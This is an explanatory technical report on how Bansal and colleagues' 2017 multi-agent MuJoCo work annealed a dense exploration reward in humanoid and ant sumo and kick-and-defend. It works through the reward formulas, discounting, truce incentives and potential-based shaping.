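# Annealing the exploration reward in MuJoCo sumo and kick-and-defend agents

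## The games, the bodies and the two kinds of reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward based on what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. If the main reward is rare, designers often add a second, more frequent one to get learning started. Annealing the second reward means gradually lowering its weight to zero during training, so that only the main reward remains by the end.

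Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, used this technique at OpenAI to train simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to play physical games against each other. Early in training, the agents earned reward at every time step for simple actions such as standing up and moving about. The team then gradually reduced this reward to zero, so that only winning and losing counted. They presented the work as a poster at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference, and released the games and trained agents for others to use. Researchers still use the games; *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of attacks on trained agents, includes both sumo and kick-and-defend among its test environments.

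### The rules

The 2017 work has four two-player games. This report covers sumo and kick-and-defend. The other two are Run to Goal, in which each agent tries to reach the opposite side first, and You Shall Not Pass, in which one agent tries to cross and the other tries to stop it.

In sumo, two agents with the same kind of body meet on a round arena. An agent wins by knocking the other to the ground or pushing it out of the ring. The winner gets +1000 and the loser −1000. If nobody wins before time runs out, both get −1000. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), who reused the games to look for weaknesses in the trained agents, note in *Adversarial Policies* that the 2017 version also counts a game as a tie if a player falls before its opponent has touched it. The agent still standing then gets −1000 as well.

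Kick-and-defend is a penalty shootout between two humanoids. The kicker has to put a ball through a goal 6 units wide. If it succeeds it gets +1000 and the defender −1000, and if the defender keeps the ball out the payments go the other way. The defender has to stay within 3 units of the goal; leaving that area ends the game and costs it 1000 points. (A successful defender can also earn extra for touching the ball and for finishing on its feet.)

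The starting positions vary at random. Bansal and colleagues found that the agents never learned to kick if the positions varied a lot from the outset, and that without any variation they learned to kick the ball only when it was in one particular spot. The researchers therefore started with a little variation and increased it during training, while also gradually changing the rewards.

All the rewards above come once, when the game ends, and together they make up the competition reward. Researchers call such a reward sparse. A dense reward comes at every time step.

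### The bodies

The games run in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that calculates, in small time steps, how jointed bodies move and what forces arise when they touch the ground or each other. According to MuJoCo's *Overview*, Google DeepMind acquired the engine in October 2021 and made its code open source in May 2022. At each step, the agent reads its sensors and sets the torque, or twisting force, at each of its motor-driven joints. It has no "walk" or "kick" command, so walking requires a sequence of torques that moves the body along without toppling it.

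The humanoid has 23 degrees of freedom (independent ways it can move) and 17 motorized joints. According to the current documentation of Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, the standard version of this body, six degrees of freedom come from the torso, which can travel and rotate freely in three dimensions. The other 17 come from the motorized joints, which are all hinges: three at the abdomen, three at each hip, one at each knee, two at each shoulder and one at each elbow. The ankles have no motors, so the body has to balance using the joints from the knees up.

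The ant is a torso on four legs, each with two driven hinges, for eight in total. Bansal and colleagues give it 12 degrees of freedom. The standard ant described in Gymnasium's *Ant* has 14, counted the same way as the humanoid's 23, with six for the free torso and eight for the hinges. Both sources list eight motors, which the agent controls.

When its motors fire at random, a humanoid falls over within a few steps, while an ant, which is low and wide, mostly stays where it is. This is the main difference between the bodies for learning. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a randomly moving ant is still a good opponent in a small arena.

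The agents receive numerical measurements of the game rather than images. An ant receives its own joint angles and velocities, the contact forces on its body, and its opponent's position and joint angles. A humanoid also receives data on its own inertia and motor forces. In sumo, the agents also receive each player's distance from the edge of the ring and the time remaining. In kick-and-defend, they receive the ball's position relative to the agent and the goal.

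### How the agents learn

Training changes the agent's policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into torques. For sumo and kick-and-defend, the team used a recurrent network, which carries some memory from one time step to the next. For each joint, the network outputs a bell curve centred on some torque, and the program draws the actual torque from that curve, so the agent's movements vary even in identical situations.

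Policy-gradient methods depend on this randomness. The agent plays many games, and a second network estimates the reward it could expect from each situation. The method then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward than estimated become more likely and actions that led to less become less likely.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can shift in one update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, divide the new probability of an action by its old probability. Once this ratio has moved a set distance from 1 in the direction that improves the objective, moving it further brings no further gain. This limit makes it safe to train on the same batch of games several times. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, their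 method averaged 0.82 with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the ratio, and −0.39 with no limit.

Bansal and colleagues used the same band. In each iteration, they collected 409,600 samples of play and then updated the policy, going over the samples three times for the recurrent networks. They departed from Schulman's recipe by using complete games instead of short stretches of play to estimate how good each action was, because the competition reward is sparse and comes only at the end of a game.

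Agents in this set-up value early reward above late reward. The quantity that training maximises is the discounted sum

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

in which r_t is the reward at time step t and γ, the discount factor, is 0.995. Each step of delay takes half a per cent off. That sounds negligible, but it compounds: a reward 138 steps away counts for half its face value, and a +1000 for winning in 500 steps' time is worth about 82 points now.

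The agents train through self-play, in which the learning agents themselves serve as the opponents. In sumo, one policy can play both sides. In kick-and-defend, the kicker and the defender have separate policies that train at the same time. Self-play is useful because the opponents improve along with the learner, so nobody has to design a series of increasingly hard exercises.

Always training against the newest opponent worked badly. In Run to Goal with ants, one agent got ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues therefore drew opponents at random from older saved versions. They later compared several ways of choosing opponents by having the resulting sumo agents play each other. Humanoids trained only against the latest version won 25 per cent of their games on average, compared with 63 per cent for those trained against opponents from the more recent half of training.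 Among ants, drawing from the whole history did best, with 50 per cent compared with 34 per cent for the latest version only. The team's explanation for the difference is that the earliest humanoids cannot stand, so beating them teaches little, whereas early ants still put up some resistance.

### Why winning is too rare to learn from

A policy-gradient method can make an action more likely only after the agent has tried it and got a good result, and an untrained humanoid in these games almost never gets one.

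To earn its first +1000, the kicker has to stay upright, walk to a ball whose position changes from game to game, and hit it hard and straight enough to cross the goal line, with a defender in the way. A kicker that gets partway through this and then falls over receives −1000, as does one that collapses on the spot. Discounting makes a late −1000 slightly less bad than an early one, which gives the kicker a weak incentive to prolong the game but no information about the ball. Bansal and colleagues call the chance of success by random action "minuscule" in most of the games.

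Some agents face less of this difficulty than others. A defender wins whenever the kicker fails, so against an untrained kicker it can lie on the ground in front of the goal and receive +1000. Gleave and colleagues found that opponents which moved at random or not at all won as often as 30 to 50 per cent of the time, even against the fully trained kickers from 2017. In sumo, the same two opponents won less than 1 per cent of the time.

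Bansal and colleagues report that the dense reward was crucial and that agents could not get started without it, though they give no win rates or learning curves for agents trained on the competition reward alone. However, Gleave and colleagues trained new opponents against the finished 2017 agents and rewarded the new opponents only at the end of each game. In sumo, the new opponent learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring, and one of the three 2017 agents fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. So a humanoid can learn some form of balance from a purely sparse reward, but the conditions made learning easier. Gleave and colleagues had dropped the rule about touching, so the kneeling agent won whenever its opponent fell by itself, and that opponent was a fixed policy with a weakness to find. Two beginners who both fall over at once under the 2017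 rules have nothing comparable to discover, and neither does a kicker, because it cannot score by kneeling.

### The dilemma and the mixing rule

The standard remedy is to reward early progress as well. Other researchers had already designed dense rewards that teach simulated bodies to stand and walk. Bansal and colleagues adapted these slightly for each game, without tuning the weights of the individual terms, and called the result the exploration reward. It doesn't have to teach the game itself, because a humanoid that can walk and gets more reward for being near the ball will occasionally knock it into the goal by accident. From then on, the agent can learn from the competition reward.

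Leaving such a reward in place has drawbacks, however. A formula for standing is easy to write, but one for a good tackle or a feint is much harder, and a designer who could write it would have to know the winning tactics in advance, which self-play should make unnecessary. An agent that always receives the designer's reward may get good at collecting it and neglect the game. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the agents also cannot start without a dense reward.

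Their way out was to make the dense reward temporary. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a plain-language account of the project, describes agents that first earn reward for things like standing and moving forward, and later only for winning and losing. The formula for the reward at time step t is

r_t = α s_t + (1 − α) R at the last step of the game,

r_t = α s_t at every earlier step,

where s_t is the exploration reward at that step, R is the competition reward, and α is the annealing coefficient, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.

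Training begins at α = 1, where the agent receives the full exploration reward and none of the competition reward. Winning or losing therefore affects its total reward only by ending the game, which stops the exploration reward it receives at each step.

When α has fallen to 0.5, the agent receives half of s_t at every step, and the last step adds 500 points for a win or subtracts 500 for a loss. Although the two rewards now have equal weights, their relative influence depends on the size of s_t and on how far away the end of the game is, because one reward comes at every step and the other only once.

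When α = 0, the agent receives no reward until the final step, when it receives the full +1000 or −1000. How well it stands and where it stands now affect its reward only by affecting the result. The weights always add up to 1, so an agent never receives both rewards in full.

In the 2017 paper by Bansal and colleagues, the coefficient α falls to zero over hundreds of training iterations, each containing many games, and does not fall within a single game. The training details make this clear, but the notation is ambiguous because the coefficient is written as α_t, with the same t that counts time steps within a game.

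## What the dense rewards paid for in sumo and kick-and-defend

Bansal and colleagues give the formulas for the exploration reward in an appendix, along with the single-agent walking reward they adapted them from. The formulas show what an agent could earn at each step before it had ever won. The sumo formula does not depend on the opponent. An agent earned the most from it by staying upright in the middle of the ring and using little force.

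### The walking reward

For the humanoid, the walking reward at each time step is

v − 0.1‖a‖² − 0.0000005‖F‖² + C.

The first term, v, is the body's forward velocity, measured along one fixed axis of the simulated world regardless of which way the body faces.

The second term is the action cost. Here a is the list of torques the agent sends to its 17 motors, and ‖a‖² is the sum of their squares, so doubling every torque quadruples this term. The impact cost is calculated the same way from F, the contact forces on the agent's own body. C is the standing bonus, which gives the humanoid 5 points if the height of its body's centre is between 1.0 and 2.0, and nothing otherwise.

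The ant's walking reward has the same four terms with different numbers:

v − 0.5‖a‖² − 0.0005‖F‖² + C.

Its standing bonus is 1 point, for a height between 0.2 and 1.0.

The action cost matters much more for the ant than for the humanoid. In Gymnasium's current humanoid, each torque can range from −0.4 to 0.4, so running all 17 motors at the limit subtracts 0.1 × 17 × 0.16, or about 0.27 points per step, compared with a bonus of 5. Gymnasium's ant has limits of −1 and 1, so full power in all eight motors subtracts 4 points per step, four times the standing bonus. Even half power subtracts 1 point, which cancels the bonus. If the 2017 bodies had the same limits, a humanoid could use its full strength with almost no penalty, while an ant lost reward by moving vigorously.

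### A larger penalty for being down

The team changed the standing bonus before using it in the games. A humanoid now got +5 at a height of 1.0 or more and −5 below that, while an ant got +1 at 0.28 or more and −1 below that. This doubled the difference between standing and not standing, from 5 points to 10 for the humanoid and from 1 to 2 for the ant. The team also removed the upper height limits, so an agent no longer lost its bonus by rising too high.

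The appendix gives no reason for this change, but the way the tasks end may explain it. In Gymnasium's walking task, an attempt ends by default as soon as the humanoid leaves the permitted range of heights, so a walker that falls gets no more bonuses. In kick-and-defend, play can go on while a defender lies on the ground. The standing term would have given that defender 0 at each step under the old rule, but now it loses 5 points per step until it gets up.

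The standing bonus has no intermediate values, so a humanoid whose body is at a height of 0.99 gets the same −5 as one lying flat.

The ant can also sink further than the humanoid before the bonus becomes a penalty. Gymnasium's humanoid starts with its torso at a height of about 1.4 and can sink by 0.4, less than a third of that height, before +5 becomes −5. The ant starts at about 0.75 and can sink by 0.47, nearly two thirds of its starting height. An ant can therefore hang low between its legs and still count as standing, whereas a humanoid in a deep crouch may not. In a separate test of balance, Bansal and colleagues counted a humanoid as fallen only when its height was 0.5 or less, so a humanoid at 0.8 would count as standing in that test but as fallen under the exploration reward.

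### Sumo

For humanoid sumo, the exploration reward at each step is

s = −0.1‖a‖² − 0.0000005‖F‖² + C − √(x² + y²),

and for ant sumo it is

s = −0.5‖a‖² − 0.0005‖F‖² + C − √(x² + y²).

In both formulas, C is the changed standing bonus, and x and y are the agent's own position relative to the centre of the ring. The square root is the straight-line distance from the centre, so an agent loses 1 point per step for every unit of distance. In its plain-language account, OpenAI likewise describes taking the humanoid walking reward, removing the velocity term and subtracting the distance from the centre. The velocity term would have been awkward in sumo because an agent that keeps running in one direction soon leaves the ring and loses.

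Suppose an agent is 1 unit from the centre. Leaving out the action and impact costs, one time step at the start of training, when the annealing coefficient α is 1, gives:

| Agent | Standing bonus | Distance from centre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, standing | +5 | −1 | +4 |
| Humanoid, fallen | −5 | −1 | −6 |
| Ant, standing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ant, fallen | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Staying up is worth 10 points per step to the humanoid and 2 to the ant. Once α drops to 0.5, it is worth 5 points and 1 point, respectively.

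The distance penalty is the same for both bodies, but it matters more for the ant because the ant's reward for standing is smaller. Getting back on its feet gains a humanoid as much as moving 10 units closer to the centre, but gains an ant only as much as moving 2 units closer. Before action costs, a standing humanoid has a positive total anywhere within 5 units of the centre, while a standing ant breaks even at 1 unit and has a negative total beyond that. The action cost reduces the ant's total further. An ant standing in the centre gets +1 if its motors are idle, but −3 if all eight are at full power under Gymnasium's limits.

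Bansal and colleagues did not tune the weights, so their ratios don't reflect a judgment about what matters most in sumo. The 5 and the 1 come from separate walking tasks, where no one had to decide how much standing should count relative to holding the centre of a ring.

The exploration reward formulas don't include the opponent. An agent alone in the ring could collect the whole reward, and two agents could both do well by standing near the middle. Drawing both agents there makes collisions likely, but no term rewards an agent for causing one. An opponent affects the exploration reward only indirectly, by knocking the agent over, shoving it away from the centre or ending the game.

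### Kick-and-defend

The kicker's formula keeps all four parts of the walking reward, with the changed standing bonus, and adds two distance penalties:

s = v − 0.1‖a‖² − 0.0000005‖F‖² + C − ‖p − b‖ − |b_x − g|.

Here p is the kicker's position and b is the ball's position on the ground, so ‖p − b‖ is the distance between them. The last term is the distance from the ball to the goal line along the length of the pitch, where b_x is the ball's position in that direction and g is the goal's.

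A kicker standing still 2 units from the ball, with the ball 5 units from the goal line, gets 5 − 2 − 5 = −2 points for that step, ignoring action and impact penalties. If it has fallen over in the same place, it gets −12. The 10-point difference comes entirely from the standing bonus, as in humanoid sumo.

The velocity term gives a kicker moving forward at 1 unit per second an extra point at each step for as long as it keeps moving. The term takes no account of where the ball is, so a kicker that walks straight past the ball keeps earning it. In Gymnasium's humanoid, a step lasts 0.015 seconds, so covering one unit at that speed takes about 67 steps. If that brings the kicker one unit closer to the ball, its distance penalty is one point smaller at every later step, even if it stops.

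Changes in the two distance penalties can cancel out. If the ball lies directly between the kicker and the goal, and the kicker knocks it one unit straight ahead without following it, the kicker gains a point because the ball is closer to the goal and loses a point because the ball is further from the kicker. A good long shot therefore earns nothing extra from the distance terms while the kicker stays where it is. If the kicker moves forward together with the ball, it keeps the whole gain. The last term also ignores sideways position, so a ball that reaches the goal line well wide of the posts gets the same credit on that term as one between them, and only the competition reward distinguishes a goal from a miss.

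The defender's formula is shorter:

s = −0.1‖a‖² − 0.0000005‖F‖² + C + |b_x − g|.

The defender's reward has no velocity term and no penalty for being far from the ball. The ball's distance from the goal line now has a plus sign, so the defender gains a point per step for each unit of distance. In the example above, with the ball 5 units out, a defender standing in front of the goal gets 5 + 5 = 10 points, and one lying down gets −5 + 5 = 0. The defender usually has little influence on the ball's distance, and it receives those 5 points per step even if the kicker never gets near the ball.

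The defender got the positive standing bonus only while it was in front of the goal area, so the bonus also rewarded it for staying in roughly the right place. The appendix does not specify whether a defender standing elsewhere received 0 or −5.

The exploration reward in kick-and-defend includes the term |b_x − g|, which has opposite signs for the two players. When the ball moves towards the goal, the kicker gains what the defender loses, and when it moves away, the reverse happens. Sumo's exploration reward has no counterpart to this term. In kick-and-defend, the exploration reward therefore creates a small contest over the ball from the first iteration, when the +1000 and −1000 for the result still have no weight.

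### Contact was a cost

The contact term in the exploration reward is the impact cost, a deduction for forces on the agent's own body. A hard tackle can therefore lower the attacker's reward, because the opponent's body pushes back on it. Agents get no reward for the force they exert on an opponent, even early in training, so the phrase "contact reward" can be misleading for these games. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017) describes a related set of sumo games, RoboSumo, that did include a dense reward for force on the opponent's torso.

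The size of the impact cost is harder to establish. The appendix describes the contact forces as clipped "to values between 1 and 1", which must be an error, because it would make every force the same. The intended range was probably −1 to 1, which is what Gymnasium's ant uses. With that range, if all 78 readings (six for each of 13 body parts) were at their limit, the impact cost for an ant would be 0.0005 × 78, or about 0.04 points per step. For a humanoid, which has a much smaller coefficient, it would be about 0.00004. Either amount would hardly matter next to a standing bonus of 1 or 5.

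The settings listed in the documentation for Gymnasium's humanoid, however, cap the total contact cost at 10 points and don't limit individual forces. (The formula on the same page instead caps the squared force before multiplying by the coefficient, which would make the cost negligible again.) With a cap of 10 on the cost itself, a combined force of about 1,400 in the simulator's units would subtract 1 point, and a violent enough collision could subtract 10, as much as the difference between standing and lying down. The documentation describes a later version of the body than the one used in 2017, so it doesn't show which rule applied then. Under either rule, the direct effect of hitting the opponent could only be to lower the exploration reward.

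This cost faded to zero along with everything else in s_t.

### The defender's two bonuses

Kick-and-defend did reward contact with the ball, but as part of the competition reward. A defender that kept the ball out got an extra 500 points at the end of the game if it had touched the ball, and another 500 if it was still standing.

A successful defence therefore earned the defender 1000 if it fell and didn't touch the ball, 1500 if it either touched the ball or stayed standing, and 2000 if it did both. The kicker received −1000 in each case, so the two players' rewards summed to zero only when the defender got 1000.

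Annealing gave these bonuses more weight as it reduced the exploration reward, because they were part of the competition reward. At α = 0, a successful defender still got 500 points if it was standing at the end.

Bansal and colleagues added the two bonuses because these made the defending look more realistic. They do not claim that the bonuses helped defenders win more often. They went further in You Shall Not Pass, where a blocker that stopped its opponent but ended up on the ground received 0 instead of +1000.

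Later results show why a designer might want such a rule. The goalkeepers that Gleave and colleagues trained on the result alone never stood up, and won by lying in positions that disrupted the kicker's behaviour. A defender can therefore win without doing anything that looks like goalkeeping, although this result doesn't isolate the effect of the 500-point bonuses, since those goalkeepers also faced fixed opponents and started without any exploration reward. When a defender from the 2017 work stays upright or reaches for the ball, that behaviour may be partly due to a reward the designers wrote to encourage it.

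### What the team released

The formulas and the mixing rule are available to anyone who wants to repeat the annealing, but a ready-made training program apparently is not. The introduction to the released code, OpenAI's *Competitive Multi-Agent Environments* (2017), explains how to install the package of games, where to find the trained policies (a folder called "agent-zoo"), and which command to run to watch them play. The demonstrations cover humanoid and ant versions of sumo and Run to Goal, plus the two games played only by humanoids.

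The package's introduction does not explain how to train an agent or mention the annealing coefficient. The underlying files may still contain either, and the environments may well calculate the separate parts of the reward. But the package is documented as a way to run the games and load finished agents. Gleave and colleagues used it this way and took their training program from a separate library, Stable Baselines.

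The collection includes three trained policies for humanoid sumo, four for ant sumo and three for each side of kick-and-defend. Within each game, the policies differ in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run. Researchers can examine these finished agents, but they would have to train new ones to see the effect of a different exploration reward.

The software's age is another difficulty. OpenAI tested the package with MuJoCo 1.31 and mujoco-py 0.5.7, which connects the engine to Python, and has since archived the code and plans no updates. According to Gymnasium's documentation, older versions of its humanoid task can report every contact force as zero when used with mujoco-py releases after 2.0. If the same fault affected a rebuilt version of these games, the impact cost would drop out of the exploration reward, and the agents would also lose the contact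 readings they normally receive as input.

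## What an agent gains by fighting or standing still as the dense reward fades

An agent that stands near the middle of the sumo ring earns exploration reward at every step until the game ends. An attack makes the game end sooner whether it succeeds or fails, so early in training an agent that attacks earns less reward. This loss shrinks as the annealing coefficient α falls.

The calculations below illustrate how the incentives shift during training, not what any trained agent did. They use the discount factor and competition rewards from Bansal and colleagues, but the game lengths, success rates and per-step totals are assumptions.

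### Standing or attacking in sumo

Take a humanoid standing 1 unit from the centre. Ignoring action and impact costs, it nets 4 points per step (5 for standing, minus 1 for distance). Its opponent is also just standing there. Suppose the humanoid has two options:

- It can stand for 500 steps until time runs out. The game is then a draw, which costs each agent 1000 points.
- It can attack, still netting 4 points per step, and settle the game at step 100. It wins with probability p and otherwise loses.

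With a discount factor γ of 0.995, one point at each of n steps is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

at the start of the game. That comes to 78.8 points for 100 steps and 183.7 for 500. At 4 points per step, the humanoid collects about 315 points of exploration reward if it attacks and 735 if it stands, so attacking gives up about 420.

Discounted to the start of the match, the −1000 for a draw at step 500 is worth only −82, while a win or loss at step 100 is worth +606 or −606. An attack that ends the match at step 100 is therefore worth 606(2p − 1) on average, where p is the probability of winning.

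Weighting the two rewards by α and 1 − α gives these totals:

standing: 735α − 82(1 − α)

attacking: 315α + 606(2p − 1)(1 − α)

Attacking is better if its total is larger. Subtracting 315α from both sides and dividing by 1 − α turns that condition into

606(2p − 1) > 420 · α/(1 − α) − 82,

and solving for p gives

p > 0.43 + 0.35 · α/(1 − α).

| α | Chance of winning needed to justify an attack |
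|---|---|
| above 0.62 | no chance is high enough |
| 0.6 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.25 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0 | 43% |

When α is above about 0.62, even a certain win is worth less than standing still for a draw. An agent with an even chance of winning doesn't gain by attacking until α drops below about 0.16, late in the annealing.

The 43 per cent that remains at α = 0 comes entirely from discounting. A draw carries the same penalty as a loss, so without discounting, any chance of winning would justify attacking. With γ at 0.995, a penalty 500 steps away counts for so little that a weak fighter still gains by delaying it.

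Ants face a similar choice for a different reason. An ant gets little reward for idling but a large penalty for using its motors. If it attacks with all eight at full power, it nets −3 points per step under Gymnasium's limits, compared with +1 for idling in the exact centre. The gap in exploration reward is again about 420 points, and at α = 0.5 the ant also needs about a 78 per cent chance of winning to justify attacking. At half power it needs about 58 per cent. These numbers are assumed too, and in practice an ant would not hold every motor at its limit for 100 steps.

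### The plain sum is a schedule stopped halfway

For comparison, Bansal and colleagues also trained agents without annealing. Throughout training, these always-dense agents received the full s_t at every step and the full R at the end of each match. The annealed agents received half of each when α was 0.5.

Every possible game therefore earns exactly twice as much under the plain sum as under the mix at α = 0.5. Doubling all the totals does not change their order, so the same policies are best under both. In the sumo example, an always-dense humanoid needs a 78 per cent chance of winning to justify an attack, and that figure never falls. (The doubling could still affect the pace of learning, because the network that estimates future reward has to fit larger numbers.)

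The always-dense agents trained on the match outcome as well as the dense reward, and winning and losing counted for the full 1000 points from the first iteration. During the first half of the annealing, the exploration reward had more relative weight for the annealed agents than for the always-dense ones. The always-dense agents differ in that this weight never falls below the level the annealed agents reach halfway through. If the always-dense agents turn out passive, a heavier exploration reward early in training cannot explain their passivity.

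### When both agents gain from a truce

When one agent wins at sumo, it gains exactly as much competition reward as its opponent loses. The exploration reward is not zero-sum, because both humanoids can collect it near the centre.

If the two agents are evenly matched, the same assumed numbers give each of them 735 − 82 = 653 points under the plain sum for standing still until time runs out. A fight that ends at step 100 gives each 315 on average, because wins and losses cancel out, so both do better by standing still. Under the competition reward alone, standing still gives each −82 and fighting gives an average of 0, so both do better by fighting.

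In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own policy. If the humanoids could only stand or attack, both standing would be an equilibrium under the plain sum unless either had more than a 78 per cent chance of winning by attacking.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) explains that a player in a two-player zero-sum game has the same expected payoff in every equilibrium, whereas a game whose payoffs don't sum to zero can have several equilibria with different payoffs. Two learners in such a game might settle into a fight or a truce, depending on how training went.

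This truce breaks down easily, however. If the opponent attacks, the game will be short anyway, so the humanoid can no longer secure 500 steps of reward by standing still and gains much less by holding back.

Kick-and-defend keeps more of the conflict between the two players, because they have opposite interests in the ball's distance from the goal line. But both can earn the standing bonus, and both stop earning it when the game ends.

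### Carrying or kicking the ball

The kicker is penalized for being far from the ball, so when it kicks the ball away it loses reward that it would keep by shuffling forward with the ball at its feet.

Again with assumed numbers, suppose that carrying the ball always scores, at step 150, and nets 3 points per step on the way. A kick settles the game at step 30 and nets 1 point per step, because the ball spends some of that time far from the kicker. The kick scores with probability q, and a miss costs 1000 points. Discounted to the start of the game, the two options are worth:

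| | Carrying | Kicking |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration reward | 317 | 28 |
| Competition reward | 471 | 860(2q − 1) |

Under the plain sum, kicking is better if 28 + 860(2q − 1) is more than 317 + 471, so q must be above about 94 per cent. Under the competition reward alone, 860(2q − 1) has to exceed only 471, so q must be above about 77 per cent.

The distance penalty explains only a small part of that difference. Even if the kick also netted 3 points per step, it would need to succeed about 91 per cent of the time under the plain sum. Most of the advantage of carrying comes from the longer game, which gives the kicker 150 steps of positive reward instead of 30. As in sumo, the dense reward favours behaviour that prolongs a game while the agent is earning positive reward.

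Annealing alone doesn't make kicking the better choice, either. Under the competition reward, a kicker that could carry the ball in every time should kick only if its shots succeeded more than 77 per cent of the time. If a better defender cut the success rate of carrying to 75 per cent, with the other numbers unchanged, a kick would need to succeed about 64 per cent of the time under the competition reward and 81 per cent under the plain sum. The kicker's best choice therefore depends on what the defender has learned, and the defender is training under the same fading reward.

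Other tasks have the same problem. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe an agent that has to ride a bicycle to a goal and also earns reward for keeping its balance. The balancing reward can add up to more than the reward for arriving, and if turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Some extra rewards do not have this effect. Lu and colleagues build on a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, who worked out which form an added reward must take to leave the best policy unchanged for a single agent. The designer gives every state of the game a number Φ, called its potential. The extra reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is then

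F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Researchers call this potential-based shaping. If the potential is minus the distance from the centre of the ring, nearly all of the agent's shaping reward comes from changes in that distance. Stepping from 3 units away to 2 earns it −0.995 × 2 + 3 = 1.01 points, and stepping back out loses it 0.985 points. Standing still 1 unit from the centre earns it 0.005 points per step, where the exploration reward would deduct 1 point.

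The proof rests on a cancellation. Added up over a game of T steps, with discounting, the extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which the agent cannot affect because it depends only on where the game started. Every policy gets the same extra total, so their ranking stays the same.

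Lu and colleagues define the potential Φ as zero at the end of an episode. A worked example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph on game theory and reinforcement learning, instead keeps the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T). Keeping the term is harmless in a task that never ends, because discounting shrinks it to nothing. It would matter in sumo, because games end at different times with the agents in different places.

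The result also extends to games with several players. Lu and colleagues prove that if each player's extra reward has this form, the Nash equilibria are the same with and without it, which Devlin and Kudenko had already published in 2011. Lu and colleagues also prove that any extra reward without this form changes the equilibrium in some game. But *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that the theorem guarantees only that the set of equilibria stays the same. Shaping can still affect which of them the learners reach.

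### Why the exploration reward lacks this form

An agent standing 1 unit from the centre receives 4 points per step. To produce that reward, the potential of the standing state would have to be −800, because 0.995 × (−800) + 800 = 4. At the end of the game, the potential would go to zero and the agent would receive another 800 points.

That end-of-game bonus would remove the incentive to stall. In the sumo example, the attacker collects 315 points of exploration reward and would then get 800 points at step 100, worth 485 when discounted to the start. The agent that stands still collects 735 and would get its 800 at step 500, worth 65. Both would total 800, which closes the 420-point gap. The actual exploration reward includes no such bonus, so an agent that ends the game early loses the exploration reward for the remaining steps.

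The standing bonus more clearly fails to fit the potential-based form. A fallen humanoid at the same spot nets −6 per step, which corresponds to a potential of +1200. Moving from standing to fallen would then have to add 0.995 × 1200 + 800 = 1994 points, and the exploration reward gives no such bonus for falling. The action cost doesn't fit either, because it depends on the torques the agent chooses and not only on the states it passes through.

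An extra reward that isn't potential-based doesn't always change the best policy in a particular game, but *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) warns that an arbitrary one can. It does in the sumo example, where a humanoid with a 60 per cent chance of winning should attack under the competition reward but stand still under the plain sum of the competition and exploration rewards. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* argues that designers who add such a reward should describe it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way to solve it. By that standard, Bansal and colleagues began training on a changed problem and gradually restored the original.

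### What annealing guarantees

Once α reaches zero, the exploration reward can no longer make a losing policy score higher than a winning one. This holds for any exploration reward, however badly designed, and the designer doesn't need to find a suitable potential function.

Later researchers turned the same idea into a general method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping. As Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, the weight on the extra reward starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after every episode until it reaches zero. The method learns separate estimates of the future task reward and the future extra reward and combines them when choosing an action, whereas Bansal and colleagues mix the rewards first and learn from the result. Forbes and colleagues add that the weight should reach zero early enough for the agent to unlearn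 any bad habits, which applies to both methods. A fixed schedule can't adapt to the quality of the extra reward. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that it may spend too long on bad advice and too little time on good advice.

But an agent with the right final objective may still not find the best policy for it. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) study a bonus whose weight also falls linearly to zero. They point out that removing the bonus does not undo the updates the agent has already made, so the agent may end up with a different policy from one that never received the bonus.

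They also derive a limit on the harm a permanent bonus can do, which shows that keeping the per-step reward small offers little protection. If the bonus is always between −b and b, it changes a policy's discounted total by at most b/(1 − γ), so the policy that looks best with the bonus can fall short of the truly best one by at most twice that. For a humanoid 1 unit from the centre under the plain sum, b is 6 and the limit is 2 × 6/0.005 = 2400 points. This exceeds the 2000-point difference between winning and losing, so the limit doesn't rule out any outcome.

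### How the early reward could affect the final policy

In the sumo example, the dense reward could keep affecting behaviour after it has faded to zero. Suppose two humanoids have learned to stand near the centre and have hardly practised attacking, so their attacks succeed only 30 per cent of the time. At α = 0, standing is worth −82 points and attacking is worth 606 × (0.6 − 1), or about −242. An agent that tries an attack does worse than usual and becomes less likely to try again. With practice it might win 70 per cent of the time, which would make attacking worth +242, but a policy-gradient method updates the policy according to its current results. The humanoids could therefore keep standing near the centre even though they are no longer rewarded for it.

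Two things make this outcome less likely. The agents' movements are partly random, so they will sometimes shove each other by accident, and a shove that wins makes shoving more likely. The exploration reward also teaches skills that remain useful after it fades, such as standing, which gives a humanoid a much better chance in a fight.

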